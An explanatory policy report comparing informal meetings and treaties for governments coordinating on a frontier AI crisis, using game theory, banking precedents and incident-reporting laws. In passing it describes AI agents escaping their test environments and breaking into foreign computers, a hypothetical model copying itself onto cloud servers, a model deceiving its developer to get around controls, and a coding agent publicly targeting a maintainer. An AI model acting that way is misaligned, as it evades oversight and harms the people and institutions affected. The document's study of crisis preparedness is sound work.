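# Informal meetings or treaties for handling a frontier AI crisis

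## The choice between informal meetings and treaties

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier AI crisis is an event in which one of these models causes or threatens harm too large or too fast for any one company or government to handle with its normal procedures. The companies sell to most of the world and run their models in data centres in several countries, so a serious failure is unlikely to stay inside one state. Governments, some of them rivals, then have to warn one another, agree on what happened and act, perhaps within hours.

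Governments can work together on a frontier AI crisis in two broad ways. They can rely on informal meetings, where officials who know one another set up a call when something goes wrong, and nobody has a legal duty to attend or to do what the meeting decides. Or they can write the duties into a treaty beforehand, and perhaps create an organisation to carry them out. Many arrangements fall between the two, and governments often use several at once.

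Governments have very few informal arrangements or treaties for handling an AI crisis. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating the response to an AI incident. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). By November the two governments were developing a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

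### Incidents, emergencies and crises

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, though some definitions exclude near misses. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, counts only events that cause actual harm, and calls a situation that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near misses and even unverified allegations. The EU's AI Act has a much narrower category, the "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), The Future Society's summary of a closed-door meeting of 36 experts, lists these definitions and explains that a narrow one misses early warnings,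 while a broad one makes them hard to find among irrelevant reports.

An emergency is an incident that demands urgent action but that one authority can manage with its existing emergency powers and plans. In a crisis, those powers and plans are not enough. Suppose hospitals use an AI model to check drug doses, and an update makes it unreliable. If one hospital catches a wrong dose, that is an incident. If hundreds of hospitals in one country get wrong doses on the same morning, and the health ministry orders them all to switch the model off, that is an emergency. If the update has also reached thirty other countries, and only the company that wrote it can work out which patients are at risk, that is a crisis.

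The word "emergency" has no settled meaning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), for instance, reserves it for catastrophic outcomes. Whether an event counts as an emergency also depends on who is responding, since a break-in that the United States could contain alone may be more than a small state can handle. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether events have crossed it, can block joint action, as it has in climate negotiations.

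### Three kinds of AI crisis

The simplest case is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the company that trained it cannot monitor the copy or switch it off. The thief, the computers and the victims may be in three different countries, and only the government of the country where the computers are can easily order them shut down. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights, the government whose help is most useful is also the one suspected of the theft.

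*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) includes weight theft in a short list of events that should be reported to other governments immediately, before anyone has shown that harm followed. The paper's reasons are that there is little time for useful action, that severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and that no single party can see both the theft and the damage it leads to.

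The second kind starts with an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by operating software on its own. During a test, or while working for a customer, the agent leaves the environment its operators meant it to stay in and breaks into the computers of a company or ministry abroad. Nobody ordered the attack, but to the victim it looks like any other foreign intrusion, and the operator's logs may be the only evidence that no human was behind it. Milder versions have already occurred. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during routine cyber tests, after similar disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a worse case, in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers.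 They ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it should consult, and what legal power it would have to make the cloud company shut the machines down.

In the third kind of crisis, a company finds, without any theft or malfunction, that its new model can discover and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Much of the world runs the same software, so every government has an interest in getting the list of flaws early and a reason to worry about who else gets it. Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic slowed the release of its model Mythos 5 because of its hacking ability (Hersman 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*). Holding back one model only delays the problem until another company reaches the same level. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Doha Forum in December that "released models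 cannot be recalled", and asked for testing before release and for crisis hotlines with China (Constantin 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*).

In all three cases, the government that needs to act depends on someone outside its borders. Mengesha and colleagues found some support for this in a small pilot that rated government capabilities against a library of AI crisis scenarios. Joint action with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. The pilot covered 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and the team treats the ranking as tentative.

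Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) observe in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail. A country can detect radiation that drifts over its border from a damaged reactor, but a copied file leaves no such trace. Companies also use their strongest models internally before release, which is often when dangerous behaviour first appears, and The Future Society notes that external documentation rules do not cover this use. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" for the resulting problem, in which the developer can see the danger building but has the least institutional reason to report it, while those who could judge the harm never see what caused it. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies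 still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out.

There are exceptions. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered one of the cases that Gomez and colleagues studied, a cluster of Russian influence campaigns, without data from AI companies. Sometimes governments hold the missing information, and companies have to wait for them to share it.

### From an ad hoc call to a treaty body

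A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Soft law consists of written commitments that states or agencies agree to follow but that are not legally binding. An informal body is a standing group of governments or agencies that was not created by a treaty and cannot bind its members. Informal convening means that those who must act meet when the need arises, with no legal duty to attend or comply. These are points on a scale of formality, and people who argue for "a treaty" or "an informal approach" often mean different points on it.

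| Form | What a government owes the others | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc call | Nothing; it can decline to join | Finance ministers on a conference call before markets open |
| Standing informal body | Nothing in law, but regular colleagues notice an absence | The Basel Committee |
| Non-binding memorandum | Whatever it signed, with no legal penalty for breaking it | Two bank supervisors agreeing to share data on a failing bank |
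| Treaty | A duty under international law | The 1986 convention on early notification of a nuclear accident |
| Treaty body with inspectors | A duty, and access for the people who check | The International Atomic Energy Agency |

The order is rough because the options differ in two ways that don't always go together: how much law they involve, and how much permanent support they have, such as staff, phone lists and regular meetings. A memorandum that two agencies sign and file away may be less useful in a crisis than an informal committee whose members talk every month. A treaty with no organisation behind it can be just as ineffective as the memorandum.

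*International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for governing AI, distinguishes full organisations with a founding charter from smaller secretariats that only help to run one treaty. Both rest on a treaty, so either can be called a "treaty body". The review also describes US policy as gradually moving away from treaties and towards non-binding agreements. An AI arrangement that needs US participation is therefore more likely to start informally than with a treaty.

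### The bodies that come up most often

The Basel Committee is an informal body of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards for banks, mainly on how much capital they must keep to absorb losses. Central bank governors set it up in 1974, after the failure of a German bank hurt its trading partners abroad. Its standards take effect in a country only when that country writes them into its own rules. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an informal body where finance ministries, central banks and regulators from major economies coordinate on financial risk. The G20 created it in 2009 out of a smaller forum, and its members take on no legal obligations by joining.

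The G7 is a group of rich democracies made up of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has no treaty or permanent staff, and each year's chair runs the meetings. The G20 adds large emerging economies, including China, India and Brazil, as well as the European Union and the African Union. Its finance ministers began meeting in 1999, and its leaders first met in November 2008, during the banking crisis.

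Since 1957, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which was created by treaty, has promoted civilian nuclear power and sent inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It also handles warnings of nuclear accidents and maintains a common scale for grading them, so that governments do not have to argue over terms during an accident. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, was also created by treaty, in 1948. Its International Health Regulations require states to report dangerous outbreaks within a fixed time. For a few diseases, such as smallpox, states must report even a single case.

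Proposals for a new AI organisation often take the IAEA as their model, while discussions of how to respond to a crisis draw more on examples from finance.

### Why finance is the usual comparison

Banking resembles frontier AI in several ways, and governments manage its risks mostly through informal bodies. Banks can fail over a weekend, they are private firms that know far more about their own condition than any government does, and a large one has creditors in dozens of countries. Wilkinson and colleagues trace both the FSB and the current Basel rules for banks to the crisis of 2007–08, and conclude from this and other cases that crisis responses work best when they can build on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Chatham House suggests extending the FSB's crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes, which governments could do without first reaching the political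 agreement that a treaty needs.

Two differences make a financial crisis easier to handle than an AI crisis. The first is that a central bank can lend to a solvent bank that has run short of cash, or lend its currency to a foreign central bank, and the lending itself removes much of the reason to panic. Nobody has a comparable resource to use in an AI crisis. The nearest equivalents are probably software repairs and the power to cut off computing capacity, and private companies hold most of both.

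The second is law. Bank regulators can already demand a bank's books, limit its business and close it. When they agree on something in Basel, each can order it done at home, so a great deal of binding domestic law backs the informal body. AI has much less law of this kind. According to The Future Society, government AI safety institutes have the technical skill but no enforcement powers, while regulators with powers lack the skill. The gap has begun to close, with reporting duties now in force in the EU and California, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that these duties depend on a government being able to trace, contain and repair whatever a company reports.

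Bank regulators had money and law behind them, so if informal coordination failed among them, that is a fairly strong warning for AI. Success would be weaker evidence, because it would be partly due to those advantages and might not carry over.

### Four tests

Speed is the time from the first warning to joint action, so it is fair to compare treaties and informal meetings as they would stand when the warning comes. Treaties take years to negotiate, but a duty to notify that is already in force needs no negotiation during a crisis, whereas an informal group may lose its first hours working out whom to invite.

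Legal force does not guarantee that governments and companies will comply with an agreement, and they may comply without it. *International AI Institutions* records the concern that a non-binding agreement may produce little more than a shared story. But Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that transparency about who will do what may be enough to improve coordination substantially, without legal commitment.

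Legitimacy depends on who takes part and on whether those left out accept the result. Making a decision more legitimate tends to make it slower. Small groups can move quickly because their members already agree on much, whereas a very broad group may take a long time to reach a weak agreement. But a group that leaves out China may leave half of the problem unaddressed.

The last test is how members behave when their interests clash and sharing a fact or keeping a promise would hurt them. This is likely to be the hardest test for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training. Routine business seldom involves such clashes, so a long and friendly record is weak evidence of how members would behave when their interests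 clash.

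## How an agreement without legal force holds, and when it breaks

A government that breaks a non-binding agreement will not end up in court, and one that breaks a treaty seldom does. Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law* that both kinds of promise hold, when they do, because breaking them leaves a government worse off. The other side can stop keeping its half of the bargain (reciprocity) or punish the breach in a way that hurts both sides (retaliation), and the government finds it harder to get others to accept its next promise (reputation). The United States and Canada kept their 1909 treaty on boundary waters for its first hundred years because each knew that if it stopped, the other would too, an incentive that would have worked without a treaty.

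Guzman and Meyer expect governments to keep treaties more often than soft law, all else equal. So it is odd that governments often negotiate a text for months and then say in it that it is not legally binding.

### Why governments choose the weaker promise

States use informal agreements partly because treaties can take years to complete. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, notes that the Limited Test Ban Treaty took eight years. SALT II, an American–Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, took seven, and the US Senate never ratified it. Informal agreements avoid ratification, attract less attention and are easier to change or drop. They can also settle matters as serious as the Cuban missile crisis, which ended with one that, in Lipson's view, included a quiet American assurance about removing missiles from Turkey.

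Informal agreements also require fewer people to take part. In the United States, a binding agreement must go through a State Department procedure that involves every interested agency, while officials who know the subject can sign a non-binding one themselves, as competition regulators routinely do. But Guzman and Meyer think lawyers overstate the importance of ratification, since most governments have no legislature that can stop the executive from making a treaty, and even a US president can conclude some binding agreements without the Senate.

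One explanation for why governments choose agreements without legal force is that punishing a state for a breach usually hurts it without compensating the other side. When one company breaks a contract with another, a court can make it pay the other company, which gains what the first loses. If Russia broke an arms treaty with the United States, other countries would trust Russia less, but the United States would not gain what Russia had lost. Two governments that expect some breaches whatever they sign may therefore prefer an agreement that does less harm to whichever of them breaks it.

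A non-binding rule is also easier to change by breaking it openly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body that then had 45 members, barred civilian nuclear trade with India in its guidelines. The United States negotiated its own deal with India in 2005–06, Congress changed American law to allow it, and in September 2008 the group exempted India. This flexibility is useful where rules go out of date quickly, as rules for frontier AI are likely to. But it mostly helps states large enough for others to follow, and states that want to cheat can use it too.

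Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, extend the argument from agreements to bodies. They found 29 informal bodies, with between four and 131 members. Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, found that such bodies grew from 27 in 1990 to more than 140, while treaty-based organisations grew only from 320 to 340. Members give up little autonomy, control who learns what, and can exchange information faster in a crisis because there is less bureaucracy. Vabulas and Snidal also expect leaders who meet repeatedly to come to trust one another, which would help in later crises, but they offer this as theory and do not measure it.

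Agreements without legal force are often vague. Scholars grade agreements by obligation (whether the text is binding), precision (how exactly it defines what each party must do) and delegation (whether a third party may interpret it and settle disputes). A text can score high on one and low on another, so a non-binding agreement could still be very precise.

*The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution* (Verdier, 2015) uses a simple model to show how imprecision reduces an agreement's value. In each possible situation, one of two governments should act, gaining f, and the other should give way, losing a smaller amount b. If the agreement doesn't settle whose turn it is, both act and neither gains anything. When the agreement settles a share α of the possible situations, the expected joint gain is α(f − b), so a text that clearly covers half of them is worth half as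 much as one that covers them all. A third party with power to interpret the text could settle the rest as they came up. In an AI crisis, the agreement might not settle which government leads the response when a company in one country runs an agent on computers in a second and the agent damages a third.

Vagueness also makes punishment harder, since a government accused of a breach can deny that the rule covered its case.

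### A disclosure game

This example shows the effect of a crisis. Suppose two governments, A and B, each hold part of the facts about an AI incident, and each must choose whether to disclose or withhold them before knowing the other's choice. In each pair of illustrative numbers, A's result comes first, and higher is better.

| | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
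| A withholds | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to disclose, A gets 4 by disclosing and 3 by withholding, so A does better by disclosing. The same is true for B, so mutual disclosure is stable without the threat of a penalty. Unfortunately, mutual withholding is also stable. If A expects B to withhold, A gets 2 by withholding and nothing by disclosing.

Which outcome occurs depends on what each government expects of the other. Let p be the probability A assigns to B disclosing. Disclosing gives A an average payoff of 4p, and withholding gives 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Disclosing is at least as good when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so A needs to be at least two-thirds confident that B will disclose. If each government is only 60 per cent confident in the other, both withhold, even though both would be better off if both disclosed.

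A meeting can supply the missing confidence. Officials who have dealt with each other for years may already be well over two-thirds confident that the other side will disclose, and for others a call in which both promise to disclose may be enough. But a promise alone is weak evidence, because a government that plans to withhold still gets 3 instead of 2 if it persuades the other to disclose. An assurance is more credible from someone who has kept earlier ones or who discloses something during the call.

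For Guzman and Meyer, the easiest case for soft law is one where governments have settled on a common practice and none expects to want to leave it. Nearly any written understanding is then enough. Their example is the Paris Memorandum, under which 27 maritime authorities inspect ships in port using common procedures.

The payoff for withholding while the other side discloses could rise from 3 to 5, for example because the incident would embarrass a national champion or because an intelligence agency wants to keep a software flaw for its own use. Withholding then gives a higher payoff than disclosing, whether the other side discloses (5 against 4) or withholds (2 against 0). This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a meeting doesn't solve it in a single round, since A would withhold even if it were certain that B would disclose.

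Repeated dealings can sustain disclosure. Suppose both governments disclose in every round until one of them withholds, after which neither ever discloses again. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much a government values the next round compared with this one. It reflects patience and the chance that there will be a next round. Disclosing throughout is worth 4/(1 − δ). Withholding now is worth 5 this round and 2 in every later round, or 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Disclosure lasts only if δ is at least (5 − 4)/(5 − 2) = 1/3. Most governments that deal with each other regularly probably value the next round at least that much.

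In a crisis, the gain from withholding may be far larger. If the 5 rises to 11 for one round, the weight needed becomes (11 − 4)/(11 − 2) = 7/9, or about 0.78. The weight needed is the same if the 11 is available in every round, because a side that cheats can collect it only once.

Suppose two governments each have a δ of 0.7 and would lose 2 points in every later round if cooperation ended. That loss is worth about 4.7 points today. In calm times a government would gain only 1 point by withholding information, so it discloses year after year. In the crisis it would gain 7 points, so it withholds, even though it is no less honest or patient than before. The agreement could never have withstood a gain that large, but the calm years didn't reveal this because the gain from withholding was always below 4.7 points.

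A crisis can also lower δ. A government that fears losing power or a war has less reason to care about the next round. Lipson argues that when states discount the future sharply, they can benefit from sacrificing a good reputation for a short-term gain. When war would be very damaging, he adds, even allies decide largely on short-term gains and losses, so states facing war don't count too heavily on their allies' promises. Reputation mattered most when the next deal was close. Lipson found, for example, that nineteenth-century states that had defaulted on their debts moved to settle them when they wanted new loans.

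The model overstates the penalty for cheating, because real governments forgive. It also assumes that a crisis raises the gain from withholding information, which isn't always true. A government whose hospitals are failing because of a foreign AI model needs help from abroad, and it can't get much without disclosing what is wrong.

All of this assumes that each government finds out when the other withholds an incident. If a withheld incident has only a one-in-five chance of coming out, the expected loss from withholding it falls from about 4.7 points to 0.93, which is less than the 1 point gained, and disclosure breaks down even in calm times. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala 2010), whose dataset covers nearly 200 treaties, says that a lack of information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation. It is likely to be a serious barrier for AI because, as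 Gomez and colleagues describe, developers can detect more than outsiders can.

### What a treaty would have to add

Signing a treaty does not by itself change these numbers. With a δ of 0.7, the government in the crisis gains 7 points by withholding and loses about 4.7 later, so a treaty has to close a gap of about 2.3 points. It could do that through penalties, inspection, or greater damage to the reputation of a government that breaks its promise.

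Guzman and Meyer point out that governments usually leave penalties out of treaties, and that the ones they include tend to be mild and to apply only to future conduct. The World Trade Organization, for example, can allow a country to raise tariffs against another that is breaking the rules, but only to make it stop. That works poorly against a government that withheld a warning for three days, because the breach is over before anyone can rule on it.

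Inspection helps more in this example. If the government that withheld information gets 2 instead of 11 when inspectors discover the incident in time, they would need to succeed only about 26 per cent of the time to make disclosure the better choice. Inspectors can also establish who was at fault, which matters for reputation because without a neutral judge the injured party may not be able to convince anyone else that a breach took place. But many treaties have no inspectors, and the Genocide Convention has no formal monitoring system. For frontier AI, inspectors would need access to company logs and unreleased models, the kind of access Wilkinson and colleagues expect China to refuse.

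That leaves reputation. Guzman and Meyer argue that a treaty is the most solemn promise a state can make, so a state that breaks one loses more of its credibility. Suppose the extra loss is worth 2 points. A government that gains less than about 4.7 points by withholding discloses with or without the treaty. Between 4.7 and 6.7, it discloses only under the treaty. Above 6.7, it withholds anyway and loses the extra 2 points. The other government doesn't gain those points, so the two together would have been better off with an informal agreement. Withholding in the crisis gains 7 points, just inside this last range, so an extra loss of 3 points instead of 2 would have been enough to make the government disclose.

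Scholars disagree about how much a state's reputation suffers when it breaks an agreement. Guzman and Meyer report two doubts, which they associate with George Downs and Michael Jones and with Rachel Brewster. A state may have several reputations, divided by subject and by partner, in which case breaking an AI treaty might do little harm to its credibility in trade talks. Or the reputation may belong to the government of the day, so that a new leader starts with a clean record and an outgoing one has little to lose. Guzman and Meyer reply that these doubts concern how strong the effect of reputation is, not whether it exists. That is fair as theory, but in a crisis the size of the effect decides whether the agreement holds. They also argue that a state's reputation is unlikely to depend on any one of its thousands of legal commitments, which suggests that the penalty for a single breach may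 be modest.

Extreme cases support the doubters. Iraq agreed with Iran in 1975 that their frontiers were "inviolable, permanent and final", but Saddam Hussein later declared the agreement null and void. Lipson thinks that nobody would trust him with another border settlement after that, but this consequence was remote when he made the decision.

Guzman and Meyer think a state will often accept stricter duties in exchange for keeping the text non-binding, which is another argument for soft law. For AI incidents, the choice might be between a treaty duty to report "as appropriate" and a non-binding list of exactly what to report and when. The list could easily be more useful, at least while states gain little by withholding information.

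Daniel Verdier is more pessimistic about informal agreements. In his model, some governments always want to cooperate and others are always tempted to cheat. Ratifying a treaty takes effort, so a government that does it shows others that it is serious. An informal agreement takes little effort, so it reveals little about which kind of government is making it. He concludes that such agreements can last only if a cheated government can turn to another partner and the temptation to cheat is mild. He finds that over the last two centuries states used informal security agreements more freely when alignments were loose, as in the Concert of Europe and after the Cold War, than when the great powers had formed rigid blocs.

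A government that wants early warnings about AI has many possible partners for some purposes, but no substitute for the United States or China. By Verdier's reasoning, this would make an informal arrangement between those two fragile. SALT II is a partial counterexample. President Reagan announced that the United States would respect the unratified treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and both sides roughly did so for several years while accusing each other of violations. The United States exceeded the limits at the end of 1986, citing Soviet breaches. The two rivals had kept a non-binding agreement going without alternative partners, but its limits were precise and each side could monitor much of what the other was doing. An agreement on AI incidents would have neither advantage unless its members built them in.

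### Shared problems and arguments over who pays

In all these examples, both governments do better if both disclose. Some decisions during a crisis offer no such common gain. If two governments have to divide a loss of 10 between them, whatever one avoids is added to the other's share, and trust doesn't change the total.

Slaughter (2004) gives the best-known optimistic account of informal cooperation in *A New World Order*. She pictures regulators, police investigators and judges governing the world through dense networks, dealing directly with their counterparts abroad instead of going through foreign ministries. Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor and a different Verdier from the one above, summarised his reply on a law blog as *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He argues that a regulator answers to a legislature, courts and voters at home, and can't pursue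 the global good for its own sake. When a common standard would burden some countries more than others, their regulators therefore disagree along national lines. A trade minister might accept a bad deal on one subject in return for a good one on another, but a bank supervisor can bargain only over banking. So the regulators either weaken the standard or adopt the one that powerful states prefer. Later, when firms at home press for looser treatment, the network cannot monitor its members or enforce the rules.

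His three case studies cover banking, securities and competition. Networks of regulators did well where interests converged, as when regulators in developed markets pursued securities fraud together or competition authorities cut delays in reviewing international mergers. They did badly at settling conflicts over who gains and who loses, and at enforcement. The Basel Committee's first capital standard raised bank capital around the world in the early 1990s, but banks then gradually won looser treatment from their national regulators, and the Committee could do little to prevent it.

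*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a reply on the same blog, defends networks by listing achievements that include bank capital rules, accounting standards and the mutual recognition of drug regulation. Both sides cite the capital rules as evidence. Both may be right, since a standard can raise capital at first and erode afterwards, but the erosion matters more for a crisis.

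Pierre-Hugues Verdier's *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (2013) separates five aims of financial cooperation. Informal bodies largely succeeded at helping one another with supervision and enforcement, and at removing barriers by harmonising some rules. They performed poorly at raising standards where domestic politics resisted, at keeping prudential standards high, and at creating joint mechanisms for situations in which acting alone makes things worse. One such situation is the failure of a bank with branches in several countries, when, he writes, each state often "simply grabs the assets it can" for its own creditors.

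On this reasoning, AI safety institutes and regulators should be able to share warnings, technical findings and test methods through informal channels. They are much less likely to agree on whose company must switch off a profitable model, who gets scarce engineers first, or who compensates victims abroad. A treaty would not remove those conflicts, but treaty negotiators can trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another. Guzman and Meyer imagine the United States getting tougher environmental standards from Mexico in return for better treatment of Mexican migrants. Presidents and prime ministers can make such trades at an informal summit too, so in disputes over who bears losses, the rank of the people in the meeting may matter more than the legal status of what they sign.

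Pierre-Hugues Verdier also questions whether the popularity of informal bodies shows that they work. When the post-war system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the 1970s, bank regulators faced new cross-border problems without a treaty or the authority to make one, so they built informal networks, which later regulators kept. Regulators like to keep their powers at home, the financial industry resists costly rules, and great powers have more influence in loose arrangements than in strong organisations. Regulators, AI companies and great powers have similar reasons to prefer informal arrangements for AI, whether or not those arrangements would hold in a crisis.

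## How an AI incident reaches other governments

A meeting or treaty body can act on an AI incident only after someone reports it. The evidence usually appears first in a company's logs. Someone at the company has to notice it, decide that it matters and tell a government, often the company's own. An official there then has to decide that another country should know and find the right person to tell. In 2026, warnings stalled at several of these steps.

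### What companies must report

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state government. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, they must do so within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York passed a similar law in December 2025 with a 72-hour limit.

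Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets incident-reporting duties for systems that the Act counts as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A report doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to send one.

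Chinese regulations also require incident reporting. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidance that sorts AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

Gomez and colleagues found that, as the laws stood in April 2026, almost none of the Californian and European triggers applied before anyone was harmed.

| Trigger | Must harm have happened first? |
|---|---|
| SB 53: someone steals a model's weights | Yes: death, injury or property damage |
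| SB 53: large-scale harm | Yes: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| SB 53: a model deceives its developer to get around controls | No |
| EU AI Act: harm to health, critical infrastructure, property or the environment | Yes |
| EU AI Act: infringement of fundamental rights | Not always |

California's law doesn't require a company to report the theft of a model's weights until the theft has harmed someone. The 24-hour rule for imminent risk doesn't change this, because it only sets how fast a company must report an incident that already qualifies.

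Even a filed report may not reach a foreign government. California's reports go to the state government, but foreign policy is Washington's responsibility, so warning Canberra or Beijing would take at least one more decision by someone else.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues also designed their own test for when an incident needs an international response. They collected 27 features that might matter from AI laws, incident databases and the practice of other fields, such as public health and finance. They kept the ones that bear on the decision, have a precedent elsewhere and are usable with the patchy information available early on. An assessor works through the resulting eight criteria in order:

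1. Was an AI system a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor of that?
2. Do existing rules exclude the field, as many exclude military uses?
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its weights, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these calls for immediate escalation, whether or not harm has followed.
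4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, the assessor judges them together.
5. What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach the top two levels of a five-level severity scale?
6. Does containing the incident take international coordination?
7. Will permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Did a near miss expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

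There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means governments need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. An incident is escalated if it meets criterion 3, or if it is both severe (criterion 5) and cross-border (criterion 6). A near miss, or a cross-border incident that isn't severe enough to escalate, leads to an alert.

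The team left out intent because responders rarely know it at the start. That is sensible for incidents involving AI agents, since a government that finds an intruder in a hospital network could warn other governments without first establishing whether the intruder was a spy or a runaway model.

The team then checked whether the criteria would have triggered an alarm in ten incidents, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. The team also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

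| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised images of real people without their consent | Escalate |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
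| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI to mass-produce fake news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network of more than 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution | Alert |
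| Indian authorities broke up an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI systems to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents where AI's part was plain. The espionage campaign, for example, triggered immediate escalation.

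The Grok images and the psychological harm to ChatGPT users were harder to assess. No single image or conversation was severe enough, so the incidents met the criteria only when the assessors grouped the images or conversations together under criterion 4. Even then, neither incident reached level 4 for any one kind of harm under the severity scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored 3 on several kinds, and the scale has no rule for combining those scores. Two of the five escalations therefore seem to have rested on the assessors' judgement that the harm was obviously severe. They were probably right, but officials from rival governments might not agree so easily.

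The school shooting is also a difficult case for the framework, which excludes it because the AI was a possible witness and not a cause. But a company with a credible warning in its own logs allegedly didn't pass it on, which is the failure international reporting most needs to prevent.

Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents themselves and acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. There is also no set of correct answers to check their judgements against. The exercise is therefore better evidence of where such criteria are hard to apply than of how often they would give the right answer.

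### Why current rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues blame the missed alarms on four design patterns. The requirement for confirmed harm is the most serious of these in a fast crisis, because the developer that sees the danger usually can't observe the resulting harm. In a shorter account of the same work, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) warn that the chance to intervene may have passed by the time anyone confirms the harm. The smallpox rule in the International Health Regulations avoids this problem.

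Current rules also judge incidents one at a time. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. The EU's AI Act mentions effects that spread at scale but gives no method for spotting a pattern. One Grok image might score 2 or 3 for severity, while millions together might score 4 or 5. The EU already handles this better in finance, where its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes firms group computer failures with the same root cause.

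Another problem is thresholds that nobody can apply in time. During an incident, a developer can't easily establish whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53's numbers are much clearer, but they are so high that a breach could cause documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still fall below them. DORA's thresholds fall between the two, and a firm can check them during an incident. They include effects on more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients, disruption for more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000. Gomez and Machado suggest that AI regulators agree on similar measurable proxies beforehand.

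The last pattern is that the rules are written for events with a beginning and an end. Psychological harm among chatbot users has neither, and it is always international, so a cross-border trigger would be active either all the time or never. Banks deal with a similar problem by tracking their fraud losses against a normal level and escalating when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The team proposes the same for AI, but companies would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI publishes figures on signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thinking, while Anthropic publishes figures on conversations that could disempower users, and the two measures only partly overlap. This problem matters a great deal for public health, but less for a crisis in which governments have hours to act.

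Better triggers alone would not fix the problem, because a trigger needs an agreed definition of the harm and someone who holds the data to apply it. Some patterns would show up only if rival companies pooled their records.

### The Grok images

In December 2025, Grok began producing sexualised images from photographs of real people, including children, reaching a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The images were public, so governments did not need to be notified, and the major ones responded within days, according to *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security.

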